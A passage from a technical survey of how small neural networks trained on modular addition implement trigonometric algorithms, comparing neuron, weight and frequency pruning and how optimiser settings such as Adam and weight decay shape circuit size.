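The false peaks at 2a and 2b arise because a and b share their incoming weights. A network with separate weights can remove them by giving each neuron a partner with the signs flipped on its weights from b and its weights to the answers. If a neuron receives u from a and v from b, the pair computes (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, which has no squared terms. The group then has six neurons, and its scores are 3 cos(w(a+b−c)), with constant amplitude. At p = 23 and one frequency, the margin is 0.11 for every pair of inputs.

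Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, derived these groups of three and six and found them in trained networks. The networks use squaring neurons and are trained on squared error, which penalises any score that differs from its target, including the false peaks. A network with 20 neurons at p = 7 ended training with exactly six neurons per frequency. When Tian removed the part of the loss that penalises the false peaks, the network ended with exactly three per frequency.

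Much wider networks also learned small groups. With 512 neurons and weight decay, at p = 23, 71 and 127, gradient descent mostly produced groups of four or six neurons per frequency, and about 95% of them matched Tian's formulas. At p = 127, about 83% of the matching groups had four neurons. A group of four leaves part of its offset term uncancelled, and a group of six at another frequency cancels the rest. Removing all the neurons of one frequency could therefore disrupt the cancellation for other frequencies. Tian's mixture of fours and sixes needs 2p neurons, or 254 at p = 127, about half of the 512 available.

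### The largest possible margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use a theorem about the margin to explain why trained networks use so many frequencies when three neurons are enough. They consider perceptrons with one hidden layer of squaring neurons and separate weights for a and b. Scaling up the weights of any such network can raise its margin, so they compare networks of the same total size. To measure size, they cube the length of each neuron's full list of weights, add up the cubes and take the cube root (the L₂,₃ norm).

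For a network of size 1 with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they proved that the largest possible margin on the complete addition table is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

In every network that reaches this margin, each neuron follows a single frequency and satisfies φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, and the network uses every frequency, as in Li and colleagues' result. The stated width requirement at p = 23 is 88 neurons, or eight per frequency, but groups of six reach exactly the same margin with 3(p − 1) neurons, or 66.

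For neurons of equal size, this way of measuring amounts to comparing the margin per neuron:

| Network at p = 23 | Neurons | Lowest margin | Lowest margin per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency, group of three | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| One frequency, group of six | 6 | 0.11 | 0.019 |
| All frequencies, groups of three | 33 | 8.6 | 0.26 |
| All frequencies, groups of six | 66 | 34.5 | 0.52 |

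The last row is the maximum. At equal total size, the lowest margin of the three-neuron network is about 3,000 times smaller.

The theorem matters for training because cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for choosing among answers, keeps falling as the margin grows. As the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the maximum margin. Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons at p = 71 with a small L₂,₃ penalty, and it approached the predicted margin. Its neurons were nearly pure single-frequency neurons, spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

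The theorem does not determine how many copies of each neuron a network keeps beyond what balance requires. Splitting a neuron into smaller copies with the same total output leaves the L₂,₃ norm unchanged. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, discourages splitting for squaring neurons. Halving all of a squaring neuron's weights divides its output by eight, so it takes eight half-size copies to replace it, and their squared weights add up to twice the original's. This fits Tian's finding that wide squaring networks end up with small groups. Halving a ReLU neuron's weights divides its output by only four. Four half-size copies can replace it with the same sum of squared weights, so weight decay does not push a ReLU network to merge its copies.

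### What this means for pruning

Accuracy is a weak guide to how much of a network is redundant. Deleting 30 neurons from the 33-neuron network in the table would leave accuracy perfect if the remaining three formed a balanced group, even though the lowest margin would fall from 8.6 to 0.0005. Deleting one neuron from the group of three lowers accuracy to 26%.

Pruning therefore has to keep sets of neurons whose phases balance, but a neuron's size doesn't indicate its phase. Three neurons of equal size with phases 0°, 60° and 120° get every answer right at p = 23. With phases 0°, 10° and 20°, their contributions point in almost the same direction, and they can produce at most four of the 23 possible answers. Magnitude pruning can't distinguish these two sets. It is especially unreliable in the 512-neuron network, where neurons with the same frequency are nearly the same size and small differences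 would decide which ones survive.

Keeping many neurons reduces the risk. If n neurons of one frequency have random phases, the typical imbalance is about 1/√n, or 0.15 for 46 neurons and 0.33 for nine. Since the offset term is twice as large as the signal, nine random neurons leave an offset about two thirds the size of the signal. Gromov found that trained networks reach a given accuracy at a smaller width than his formula with random phases, because gradient descent adjusts the phases to cancel. Pruning that ignores phases loses some of that adjustment. Greedy pruning can detect an imbalance because it measures performance after each removal.

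### From squaring to ReLU

Most of the networks that researchers prune use ReLU neurons, to which the results above only partly apply. A ReLU neuron's output is half its input plus half its input's absolute value. The absolute value behaves much like the square and produces the same signal, cos(w(a+b−c)), when the output phase is twice the input phase. As in the pizza variant, the factor multiplying this signal is not squared, so the signal weakens less for nearly opposite pairs. At p = 23 the smallest factor is 0.068, compared with 0.0047 for squaring neurons.

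Experiments that swap the activation function after training support this. The 512-neuron network kept 100% accuracy when the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. With the plain input or its cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance. Those two functions are odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output, so they lack the even part that produces the signal. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports similar results for ReLU perceptrons at p = 113, even when some training answers were wrong. The dominant waves in those networks approximately satisfied φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, and replacing ReLU with the square preserved or improved test accuracy.

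The exact three-neuron construction does not carry over to ReLU, which equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part adds terms that depend on φ and 3φ. These terms must also cancel, and they don't with phases of 0°, 60° and 120°. The |x|/2 part also contains weaker waves at higher multiples of the frequency, which a finite group of neurons can cancel only approximately.

The network can still give the right answer when the cancellation is only approximate. Five ReLU neurons of equal size, with phases 72° apart, always bring the scores within about 1.5° of the right direction. The right answer gets the highest score if this error is less than half the gap between neighbouring answers. Half the gap is 7.8° at p = 23 and 1.6° at p = 113, so five neurons are enough for both, though only just at p = 113. At p = 127 this arrangement starts to make mistakes. Three squaring neurons work for every odd prime,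 while the number of ReLU neurons needed at a single frequency appears to grow with p. Gromov likewise found that his formula needs a larger width to reach 100% accuracy with ReLU. Huang and Li proved a minimum width for ReLU networks, but it grows with the number of inputs being added and doesn't restrict the width when there are only two.

Trained ReLU networks have far more than five neurons per frequency. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer at p = 59 with its attention fixed to a constant, which leaves the addition to its 512 ReLU neurons. The model used four key frequencies, with an average of 128 neurons each. The researchers treat each group of neurons as a numerical estimate of an integral over all phases, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve. With infinitely many neurons, the unwanted terms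 would vanish. With the trained ones, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%. On this account, the extra neurons refine the estimate, and pruning them makes it coarser.

Other networks were less regular. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts, and in 100 of them each neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. Only 54 of those 100 passed the researchers' test for roughly even phases.

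ReLU neurons also carry a useful second frequency. In Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network at p = 71, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of the power in a neuron's incoming weights. Yip and colleagues found that the next strongest is usually twice the main one, with a phase that makes it add to the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite. As a result, plain cosines of w(a+b−c) fit the whole network's scores better (R² = 0.98) than cosines shrunk by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| do (R² = 0.86). A ReLU circuit reduced to one pure wave per neuron would lose this correction, even if its phases balanced perfectly.

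## Removing the smallest weights and the weakest neurons

The simplest way to shrink a network trained on modular addition is to delete its smallest weights or weakest neurons and test whether it still adds correctly. This often works until most of the network is gone. How much can be deleted depends heavily on the training settings, even among networks that run the same algorithm.

### Pruning weight by weight

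Manning-Coe and colleagues pruned individual weights in their one-hidden-layer ReLU perceptrons, which add modulo 113. Each network has 512 neurons and 174,193 parameters. They trained on 70% of the pairs and controlled grokking by multiplying all the starting weights by one number. Networks with a multiplier above about 0.4 grokked, and those with a smaller multiplier generalised without a delay. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy with the same Fourier features.

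To prune a network, they ranked the weights of each layer by absolute value, set the smallest share to zero in every layer and measured test accuracy without retraining. They repeated this for shares from 0 to 1. Plotting accuracy against the share removed gives a curve, and the compressibility score is

c = 1 / (1 − area under the curve)

If a network kept perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights were removed and then failed completely, the area would be 0.8 and c would be 5, since a fifth of the weights would be enough. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% to zero, the area would be 0.5 and c would be 2.

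Ranking each layer separately matters because layers differ in scale. Ranking all the weights of a network together made more pruning seem possible without hurting performance. This has been attributed to the many insignificant weights in the last layer, which such a ranking deletes first.

The size of the starting weights made no significant difference to compressibility among the networks that grokked. Among those that learned steadily, smaller starting weights gave more compressible networks but also a higher final training loss. Compressibility was linearly related to training loss but showed no relationship with test loss. Manning-Coe and colleagues call this range of settings the compressive regime.

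The regime depends on the batch size, the number of training pairs used in each update. It appeared with batches of 64 but not with batches of 200. Batches of 200 give about 45 updates per epoch instead of 140, so weight decay acts about a third as often over the same number of epochs. That could explain the difference, but so could the lower noise in each update. Steady learning does not by itself make a network easier to prune.

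### The most compressible network

The best result came from raising the weight decay tenfold, to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and starting from small weights. Manning-Coe and colleagues could then cut 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. They reported 25-fold compression, five times the best result at the lower weight decay. The share of weights a network needed to keep 95% accuracy fell suddenly, from about 32% with a starting multiplier of 2 to only 5% with a multiplier of 1. Raising the weight decay by just another 30% stopped these networks from learning.

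About 8,700 weights survive a 95% cut. A complete neuron in this network has 339 weights, so the survivors would fill about 26 neurons.

However, the mean IPR of these networks was almost ten times lower than usual. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that the Fourier representation was breaking down. Among the milder networks of the compressive regime, the more compressible ones also had lower IPRs. At batch size 200, though, grokked and steadily trained networks had similar IPRs.

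This conflict plausibly arises because a cosine wave has only one frequency but is nonzero at almost every input, so weights that follow it are not sparse. If a neuron's weights follow a pure cosine and pruning removes the smaller half of them, the remaining weights still hold 82% of the squared length, but the smooth wave becomes a row of separate humps and its IPR falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. A network can lose many weights harmlessly only if it doesn't depend on smooth waves, or if many of its neurons hardly matter.

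The second possibility makes the mean IPR harder to interpret, because the mean counts every neuron equally, however small its weights. A network with hundreds of nearly dead neurons, whose tiny weights follow no particular wave, would have a low mean even if its few active neurons were still close to single frequencies. Strong weight decay can produce such neurons, so an average weighted by each neuron's influence would be a better test of whether the algorithm was breaking down.

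Compressibility also changes during training. With grokking, it peaked just after the plateau, at 67% above its later level. With steady learning, the peak was 50% above the later level. Compressibility then declined as the neurons' IPR rose. The peak appeared in every modular addition run, including those with large batches, so it is separate from the compressive regime. Its timing suggests that the best time to prune weights is soon after a network generalises, before its waves become purer.

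### Other ways of ranking weights

Manning-Coe and colleagues also tried removing the weights with the lowest Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a weight changes slightly. Fisher information separates important from unimportant weights more sharply than size does, but pruning by it worked worse than magnitude pruning, which they call puzzling. It may work worse because Fisher information measures the effect of small changes, and deleting a weight can be a large change.

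*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) describes a transformer that appears incompressible. The network has two layers and about 303,000 parameters, and it learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together. Xu ranked the changes that training had made to the weights by size and undid the smaller half. The remaining half held 99.3% of the total squared change, but accuracy fell to chance. It began to recover only when Xu kept 80% of the changes.

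Undoing a change is a harsher test than ordinary pruning because it returns a weight to its random starting value, while pruning sets it to zero. If weight decay has shrunk an unneeded weight from 0.1 to almost nothing, pruning removes what little is left, but undoing the change restores the initial noise. Xu's result therefore shows that a small share of the squared size can be essential to the solution, but not that the transformer would fail under magnitude pruning.

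### Pruning whole neurons

Deleting whole neurons leaves the surviving neurons' waves intact, because those neurons keep all their weights. The most detailed experiments are in *Grokking Can Be Steered* by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026). Their standard perceptron adds modulo 31 and has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each. They trained on 60% of the 961 pairs and pruned only the first hidden layer, so the sizes below exclude the second.

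The researchers used both magnitude and greedy pruning, without retraining. Magnitude pruning removes the neurons whose outgoing weight vectors have the smallest norm (length). Greedy pruning removes the neuron whose removal raises the training loss least, then measures that rise again for every remaining neuron before the next removal. Reducing 2,048 neurons to 73 this way takes about 2.1 million evaluations of the network, while magnitude pruning needs only one sort. For both methods, the researchers used the test pairs only to measure accuracy.

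They also scored how evenly a layer uses its neurons. If aⱼ is the outgoing norm of neuron j and the layer has n neurons, the circuit participation is

PR = (Σaⱼ)² / (n Σaⱼ²)

For four neurons with norms 1, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 16/(4 × 4) = 1. With norms 2, 2, 0 and 0, it is 16/(4 × 8) = 0.5. Multiplying the score by n gives the effective number of neurons, which is four in the first example and two in the second. The standard network scored 0.60, or about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 of its neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing norms below a tenth of the layer's average.

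Sager and colleagues compared this reference network with two others trained differently. In the equalised network, they rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the layer's average gradient size before every update, without changing its direction. The gain network multiplies each neuron's input by a trainable number, its gain, which also undergoes weight decay. All the perceptrons used the trigonometric algorithm, and greedy pruning kept most of that structure. The table gives the number of neurons left at 95% test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

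| Network | Neurons before pruning | Circuit participation | Left by greedy pruning | Left by magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, reference | 256 | 0.594 | 70 | 88 |
| Perceptron, equalised | 256 | 0.993 | 155 | 215 |
| Perceptron, decayed gains | 256 | 0.096 | 24 | 25 |
| Perceptron, reference | 2,048 | 0.168 | 73 | 143 |
| Perceptron, equalised | 2,048 | 0.999 | 171 | 1,692 |
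| Perceptron, decayed gains | 2,048 | 0.009 | 18 | 18 |
| Transformer, reference | 4,096 | 0.609 | 140 | 258 |
| Transformer, equalised | 4,096 | 0.994 | 462 | 1,120 |

Making the perceptron eight times as wide hardly changed how many neurons greedy pruning kept. The reference circuit grew from 70 neurons to 73, and the gain circuit became slightly smaller. The training method had a much larger effect. At a width of 2,048, greedy pruning left 33 to 98 neurons in the reference networks, 138 to 229 in the equalised ones and 14 to 22 in the gain networks. In every run, the equalised circuit was at least seven times the size of the gain circuit.

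Circuit size also depends on the accuracy required. The test set has 384 pairs, so 95% accuracy allows 19 wrong sums. The reference transformer needed 111 neurons for 90% accuracy, 140 for 95%, 249 for 98% and 364 for 99%. Starting accuracy matters too. At a width of 256, the equalised perceptron began at 98.0% and the reference at 99.8%, so the equalised one had less accuracy to lose. Sager and colleagues therefore also stopped pruning two percentage points below each network's starting accuracy. The equalised circuit was still 1.8 times the size of the reference circuit at that width, and 2.6 times the size at a width of 2,048, where both networks started at 99.8%.

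### Why some neurons fall out of use

The explanation is that, during training, the gradient pushes each neuron's weights towards values that reduce the loss, while weight decay pulls them towards zero. Sager and colleagues found that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the rest of the update, including weight decay.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, makes this comparison decisive. The reference network uses Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of its recent size. If g is the gradient, w the weight and λ the strength of the decay, Adam forms running averages m of g + λw and v of its square, and changes the weight by

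−η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, multiplying g + λw by a constant barely changes the step, so only the ratio of the gradient g to the decay term λw matters. If the decay term has size 1 and the gradient has size 10, the step mostly improves the neuron. If the gradient has size 0.1 instead, Adam takes a step of about the same length, but most of it shrinks the neuron.

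Shrinkage can then reinforce itself. The error signal reaches a neuron through its outgoing weights, so when those weights shrink, the neuron's gradient shrinks too, and weight decay makes up even more of each update.

In the reference runs, the circuits became more concentrated during the grokking delay, while the networks were building the general solution. Circuit participation was at least 0.997 around epoch 100, when the networks had just fitted their training pairs. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed little afterwards.

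Researchers had seen similar effects in image networks. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained a seven-layer convolutional network with Adam and this kind of decay, and about 70% of its filters, the equivalent of neurons, became inactive. Ordinary gradient descent reached comparable accuracy with no inactive filters. They suggest that filters which respond to few images receive few useful gradients, while the decay acts on them at every step. They also found that batch size affects how many filters disappear, which makes the batch-size effect in Manning-Coe and colleagues' perceptrons less surprising. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) explains mathematically why the effect is fast. Once decay dominates, Adam needs on the order of log log(1/δ) steps to shrink a weight to size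 δ, compared with log(1/δ) for gradient descent with momentum.

### Testing the explanation

Equalising the gradients changes both their sizes and their ratio to the decay term. To separate these effects, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient, the decay term or both for each neuron in the first hidden layer.

| Gradient | Decay term | Circuit participation | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
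| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.606 | 84 |
| Equalised | Unchanged | 0.993 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Divided by the equalising factor | 0.993 | 0 |
| Equalised | Multiplied by the equalising factor | 0.574 | 92 |

Changing only the decay has the same effect as equalising the gradients. When the researchers equalised the gradients but kept their ratio to the decay, the circuit remained concentrated. This is strong evidence that the concentration depends on that ratio.

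Another experiment tested whether some neurons have larger gradients simply because they are more useful. At every step, the researchers assigned the reference network's gradient sizes to the neurons at random. The sizes were as unequal as before, but no neuron stayed at a disadvantage for long, and participation rose to 0.992. When they instead gave each neuron a fixed share, assigned at random before training, participation followed the imposed inequality. A neuron can therefore drop out because of a persistent disadvantage unrelated to its role in the computation.

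The disadvantage must also apply to each neuron individually. When groups of eight or more neurons shared one rescaling factor, the circuit stayed about as concentrated as the reference. Participation rose to 0.70 with groups of four, 0.75 with pairs and 0.99 with a separate factor for each neuron. But separate factors raise participation only if they change the balance between the gradient and the decay. Adam-mini, an optimiser that normalises each neuron's gradient and decay together, gave a participation of 0.586 and a greedy circuit of 72 neurons, almost the same as Adam.

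Sager and colleagues also changed the training of networks that had already grokked. Switching a reference network to equalised gradients raised participation from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Switching an equalised network to the reference rule lowered participation from 0.99 to 0.72 after 30,000 epochs, and it was still falling. Without a switch, both kinds of network kept their participation level for 200,000 epochs. The task and data stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

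In the wide transformer, the important term is Adam's ε. This network uses AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay outside the division by gradient size. Late in training, the running gradient sizes for the neurons' incoming weights fell to a few times 10⁻¹¹, far below the ε of 10⁻⁸. The denominator was then almost entirely ε, so Adam no longer compensated for small gradients. Adjusting ε for each neuron raised participation from 0.61 to 0.98. But equalising the gradients while keeping their proportion to ε still raised it to 0.82, so this explanation accounts for only about half of the effect here.

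In the gain networks, decay can shrink either a neuron's gain or its outgoing weights to zero. Equalising only the neuron's incoming gradients does not prevent this, which is why these networks use so few neurons.

### Compressibility and tolerance to deletion

A network that is easy to prune is not necessarily robust. Sager and colleagues compared the reference and equalised perceptrons at width 256 by deleting neurons in five orders. The scores in the first two rows are areas under the accuracy curve, scaled so that the best possible score is 1.

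| Order of deletion | Measure | Reference | Equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Area, up to 80% deleted | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing norm first | Area, up to 80% deleted | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most harmful first | Neurons deleted before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing norm first | Share deleted with accuracy still at 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Least harmful first | Neurons deleted with accuracy still at 90% | 191 | 160 |

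The equalised network does better than the reference network when deletions are random or target important neurons, but worse when they target unimportant neurons, because the reference network has more of those.

A simple model explains the result for random deletion. Suppose the right answer's score is a sum of positive contributions, one from each neuron, and we delete half the neurons at random. The remaining score varies by about 1/√N of its average, where N is the effective number of neurons, which gives 8% for 154 effective neurons and 6% for 254. Real contributions can be negative and have to cancel, so the model predicts only which network should do better.

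How a network gets even norms seems not to matter. In another set of networks, Sager and colleagues left the gradients unchanged and forced the outgoing norms to be nearly equal after each update. These networks scored 0.777 under random deletion, the same as the equalised networks in that experiment.

The nearly unused neurons contributed almost nothing to addition, but they were available to learn another task. When the researchers retrained addition networks on subtraction, the reference network reached 90% accuracy after about 650 epochs and the equalised one after about 1,480. Deleting the reference network's nearly unused neurons before retraining left its accuracy on addition at 99.6%, but it then took about 1,200 epochs to reach 90% on subtraction.

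### Why size is a poor guide

Magnitude pruning assumes that small parts matter less, but the size of a ReLU neuron's weights is partly arbitrary. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten makes its activity ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the increase. The network computes the same function, but pruning by outgoing norm would now remove this neuron much earlier.

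One proposed measure is the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output, which rescaling doesn't change. These products provably limit how far the outputs can move when the weights change. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, with one-hot inputs, deleting a neuron changes the scores by at most the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights times the same sum for its outgoing weights. However, the products don't show whether the phases of the remaining neurons balance.

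In practice, weight decay limits this problem because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when a neuron is scaled so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal norms. To check that rescaling did not cause their results, Sager and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's outgoing norm by its average activity. On this measure, participation rose from 0.34 in the reference network to 0.81 in the equalised one. It rose from 0.42 to 0.80 when they measured how much deleting each neuron changed the correct answer's score.

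Size is a worse guide to which neurons can be removed when all the neurons have about the same norm. In the equalised perceptron with 2,048 neurons, magnitude pruning kept 1,692 at 95% accuracy, while greedy pruning kept 171. In the gain network, the unused neurons had norms close to zero, and both methods kept 18.

Circuit participation has the same limitation because it is also computed from the norms. A 256-neuron perceptron trained with AdamW scored 0.931, equivalent to 238 effective neurons, yet greedy pruning reduced it to 77 neurons. The Adam reference scored only 0.594 but was pruned to a similar size, 70 neurons. Similar norms across neurons therefore don't prove that a network needs all of them.

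Measuring the effect of deleting a neuron can also be misleading. In the AdamW networks, between 20 and 50 neurons became active on every input and added a constant offset to the scores. Setting one of them to zero made it look important, but replacing them all with their average activity changed test accuracy by at most 0.003. Greedy pruning that replaces neurons with zero may therefore keep some that only contribute a constant.

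### Why greedy search gives only an upper bound

If greedy pruning leaves a working set of 73 neurons, the smallest working set has at most 73. It could be much smaller, because greedy pruning tests one removal at a time and never restores a neuron.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer parts. In their example, a logic circuit should output the input x₂, and it combines its parts by exclusive or (XOR), under which two equal values cancel. If the parts are x₂, x₁ and x₁, the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is right. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a working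 circuit with one part.

Modular addition has the same problem because neurons cancel each other's unwanted terms. At p = 23, a network of six squaring neurons, in two balanced groups of three with frequencies k = 1 and k = 5, gets every sum right. Removing any one neuron unbalances its group and makes some answers wrong, so the network is locally minimal. But if a whole group is removed, the remaining three neurons still get every sum right.

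Greedy pruning could find the smaller circuit only if it continued after the first mistakes and happened to remove the rest of the same group. Sager and colleagues' curves show accuracy recovering in this way, but the effect is small. Their main sizes come from stopping when accuracy first falls below 95%. Using the smallest size with at least 95% accuracy anywhere on the curve instead lowered the averages for the widest perceptrons from 73, 171 and 18 to 71, 162 and 17.

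Checking every subset would find the true minimum, but there are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 18 neurons out of 2,048. Hadad and colleagues show that if a greedy search is repeated until no single part can be removed, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of parts. This guarantees only a locally minimal result, so a smaller subset may still exist.

### What the size of a circuit measures

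A pruned circuit gives an upper bound on the number of neurons a task requires. One gain network kept 95% accuracy at p = 31 with 14 neurons in its first hidden layer, so a network of that type needs at most 14 there to reach that accuracy. The equalised network's 171 neurons are the number greedy pruning had to keep after one kind of training, and they give no further information about the task. Even 14 may not be the minimum, because three squaring neurons are enough in theory, although that construction uses a different activation and has no second hidden layer.

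Sager and colleagues conclude that a sparse circuit found in a network trained with Adam is a property of that training run. This is largely right, but the task also affects the circuit's size when the training rule is fixed. In their reference perceptrons, circuit participation was about 0.60 for addition and 0.43 for multiplication modulo the same prime. A single network isn't enough to separate the effect of the task from that of the training run.

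Sager and colleagues trained the transformer design that Nanda and colleagues made standard. At p = 113, with 512 neurons and AdamW, its participation was already 0.955, and equalising the gradients made no difference. At p = 31, with 4,096 neurons and somewhat different training settings, the circuit was concentrated, with a participation of 0.61. A researcher who had pruned only one of these transformers could have concluded, depending on which one, that modular addition spreads over almost the whole neuron layer or that it leaves much of the layer unused.

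The effect also appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters, where Adam with the same kind of decay left 24% of the units in the neuron layers nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each unit reduced this to 1.3% and slightly improved the model's loss on new text. The share of units that pruning could have removed with little effect on performance thus depended mainly on the decay.

Researchers can estimate how many neurons a task needs by training the same architecture under several learning rules, pruning each network to the same accuracy and taking the size of the smallest circuit as an upper bound. If they want to know how a particular network distributes its computation, they have to prune that network and report the circuit's size together with the optimiser, weight decay, accuracy threshold and order of removal.

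## Removing neurons compared with removing frequencies

A cosine has one frequency but hardly any zeros, so whether a circuit looks sparse depends on the coordinates used to write its weights. Researchers can set frequencies to zero instead of removing weights or neurons. In networks that have memorised wrong answers, this recovers modular addition much better than removing neurons does.

### Deleting frequencies from the scores

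Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from their transformer's scores without changing its weights. For each answer c, they took the 113 × 113 table of scores over all pairs (a, b) and used a two-dimensional Fourier transform to write it as a sum of waves in a, waves in b and products of the two. They set some of these components to zero, transformed back and measured the loss.

Their restricted loss keeps the constant term and 20 components. For each of the five key frequencies w, these components are the four products of a sine or cosine of wa with a sine or cosine of wb, which make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The excluded loss removes only the key frequencies, and the researchers measure it on the training pairs. They reasoned that removing five frequencies should hardly affect memorised answers, which should be spread over all the frequencies, but would disrupt the trigonometric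 algorithm, which needs exactly those five.

Deleting everything except the key frequencies improved the trained network's performance. Keeping 40 of the 12,769 components lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In four networks with other random starting weights, the same kind of deletion lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the key frequencies from those four networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the loss of 4.7 from a uniform guess.

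Deletions inside the main network had similar effects. Projecting the neurons' activity onto the ten key-frequency directions halved the loss, and removing those directions raised it to 5.27. The network already answered every pair correctly, so the lower loss means that the right answer outscored the others by a wider margin, and that the filtered scores are cleaner than the network's actual scores.

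Nanda and colleagues used the two losses to identify when each phase of training occurred. During memorisation, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, and the restricted loss stays high. Once the circuit starts to form, the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. Both measures rely on the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can compute them only after training. To avoid this problem, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest.

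Removing any one key frequency from the transformer raised its loss considerably. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, tolerated the removal of any single frequency, but their performance collapsed as more were removed.

Sager and colleagues ranked the input frequencies of networks at p = 31 by their power in the first layer and tested accuracy after keeping or removing the top few. For comparison, they repeated the test with frequencies drawn at random, 20 times per network. The comparison showed that the networks relied on a small set of frequencies.

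### A projection that can add by itself

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) avoided choosing key frequencies. They put the scores of a one-layer transformer at p = 113 into a list of 113³ numbers, about 1.4 million, with one entry for every combination of a, b and c. Each of the 56 frequencies defines another list of that length, with entries cos(w(a+b−c)). These 56 lists are at right angles to one another and span what they call the trigonometric subspace. They counted the part of the scores inside this subspace as trigonometric and the rest as memorisation. To obtain networks that only generalised, they required more than 95% of the size of the scores to lie inside the subspace.

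They warn that this method overestimates the trigonometric part. Memorised and computed answers are the same on training pairs, so the projection counts some memorisation as part of the algorithm.

The error can be large. For example, a pure lookup table might store 30% of the pairs, with a score of 1 for the right answer to each stored pair and 0 everywhere else. Its projection onto each frequency has an amplitude of 2 × 0.3/113. For every pair, including the 70% that the table never stored, the sum over the 56 frequencies gives the right answer a score of 0.297 and each wrong answer a score of −0.003. The projected table adds perfectly even though the original contains no method for adding. The method comes from the projection, which averages the scores over all combinations with the same value of a + b − c.

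Restricted loss is less vulnerable to this error. Keeping only five frequencies would leave under 3% of the right answer's score, so unless the table's scores were very large, the network's probabilities would be nearly uniform and its loss would stay high. A low restricted loss is therefore good evidence for the algorithm, while high accuracy after such a projection is weak evidence.

A good fit to the subspace also doesn't show which variant of the algorithm a network uses. Sager and colleagues constructed artificial scores that followed the pizza variant exactly, and the trigonometric waves still explained 81% of the variance. Adding the pizza variant's own terms raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for the artificial scores, but by at most 0.12 points for their trained networks.

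### Small sets of neurons in another task

Early evidence that a few neurons can come to dominate a network's output during grokking was found in sparse parity, a different task. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network must learn which three. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) trained perceptrons with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples.

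Merrill and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could without changing any of the network's predictions, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. They called what was left the active subnetwork. It shrank by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise, and in five runs it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Shortly before the transition, the weights of these neurons started to grow quickly, while those of most other neurons decayed. Merrill and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the share of test examples on which the small subnetwork and the full network agreed. At grokking, the two came to agree on every test example, and the neurons outside the subnetwork then matched the full network's answers less often.

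Merrill and colleagues noted that they had found sparsity in neurons, while Nanda and colleagues had found it in frequencies. The difference between the tasks could explain this. The parity task depends on only three of its 40 inputs, and Merrill and colleagues wrote down exact solutions with eight and six neurons. A solution with four also exists, but their networks did not find it. In modular addition, every possible value of each input matters, and extra neurons with different phases help cancel unwanted terms. A small set of neurons that computes parity therefore doesn't imply that one exists for modular addition.

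### Pruning neurons by their periodicity

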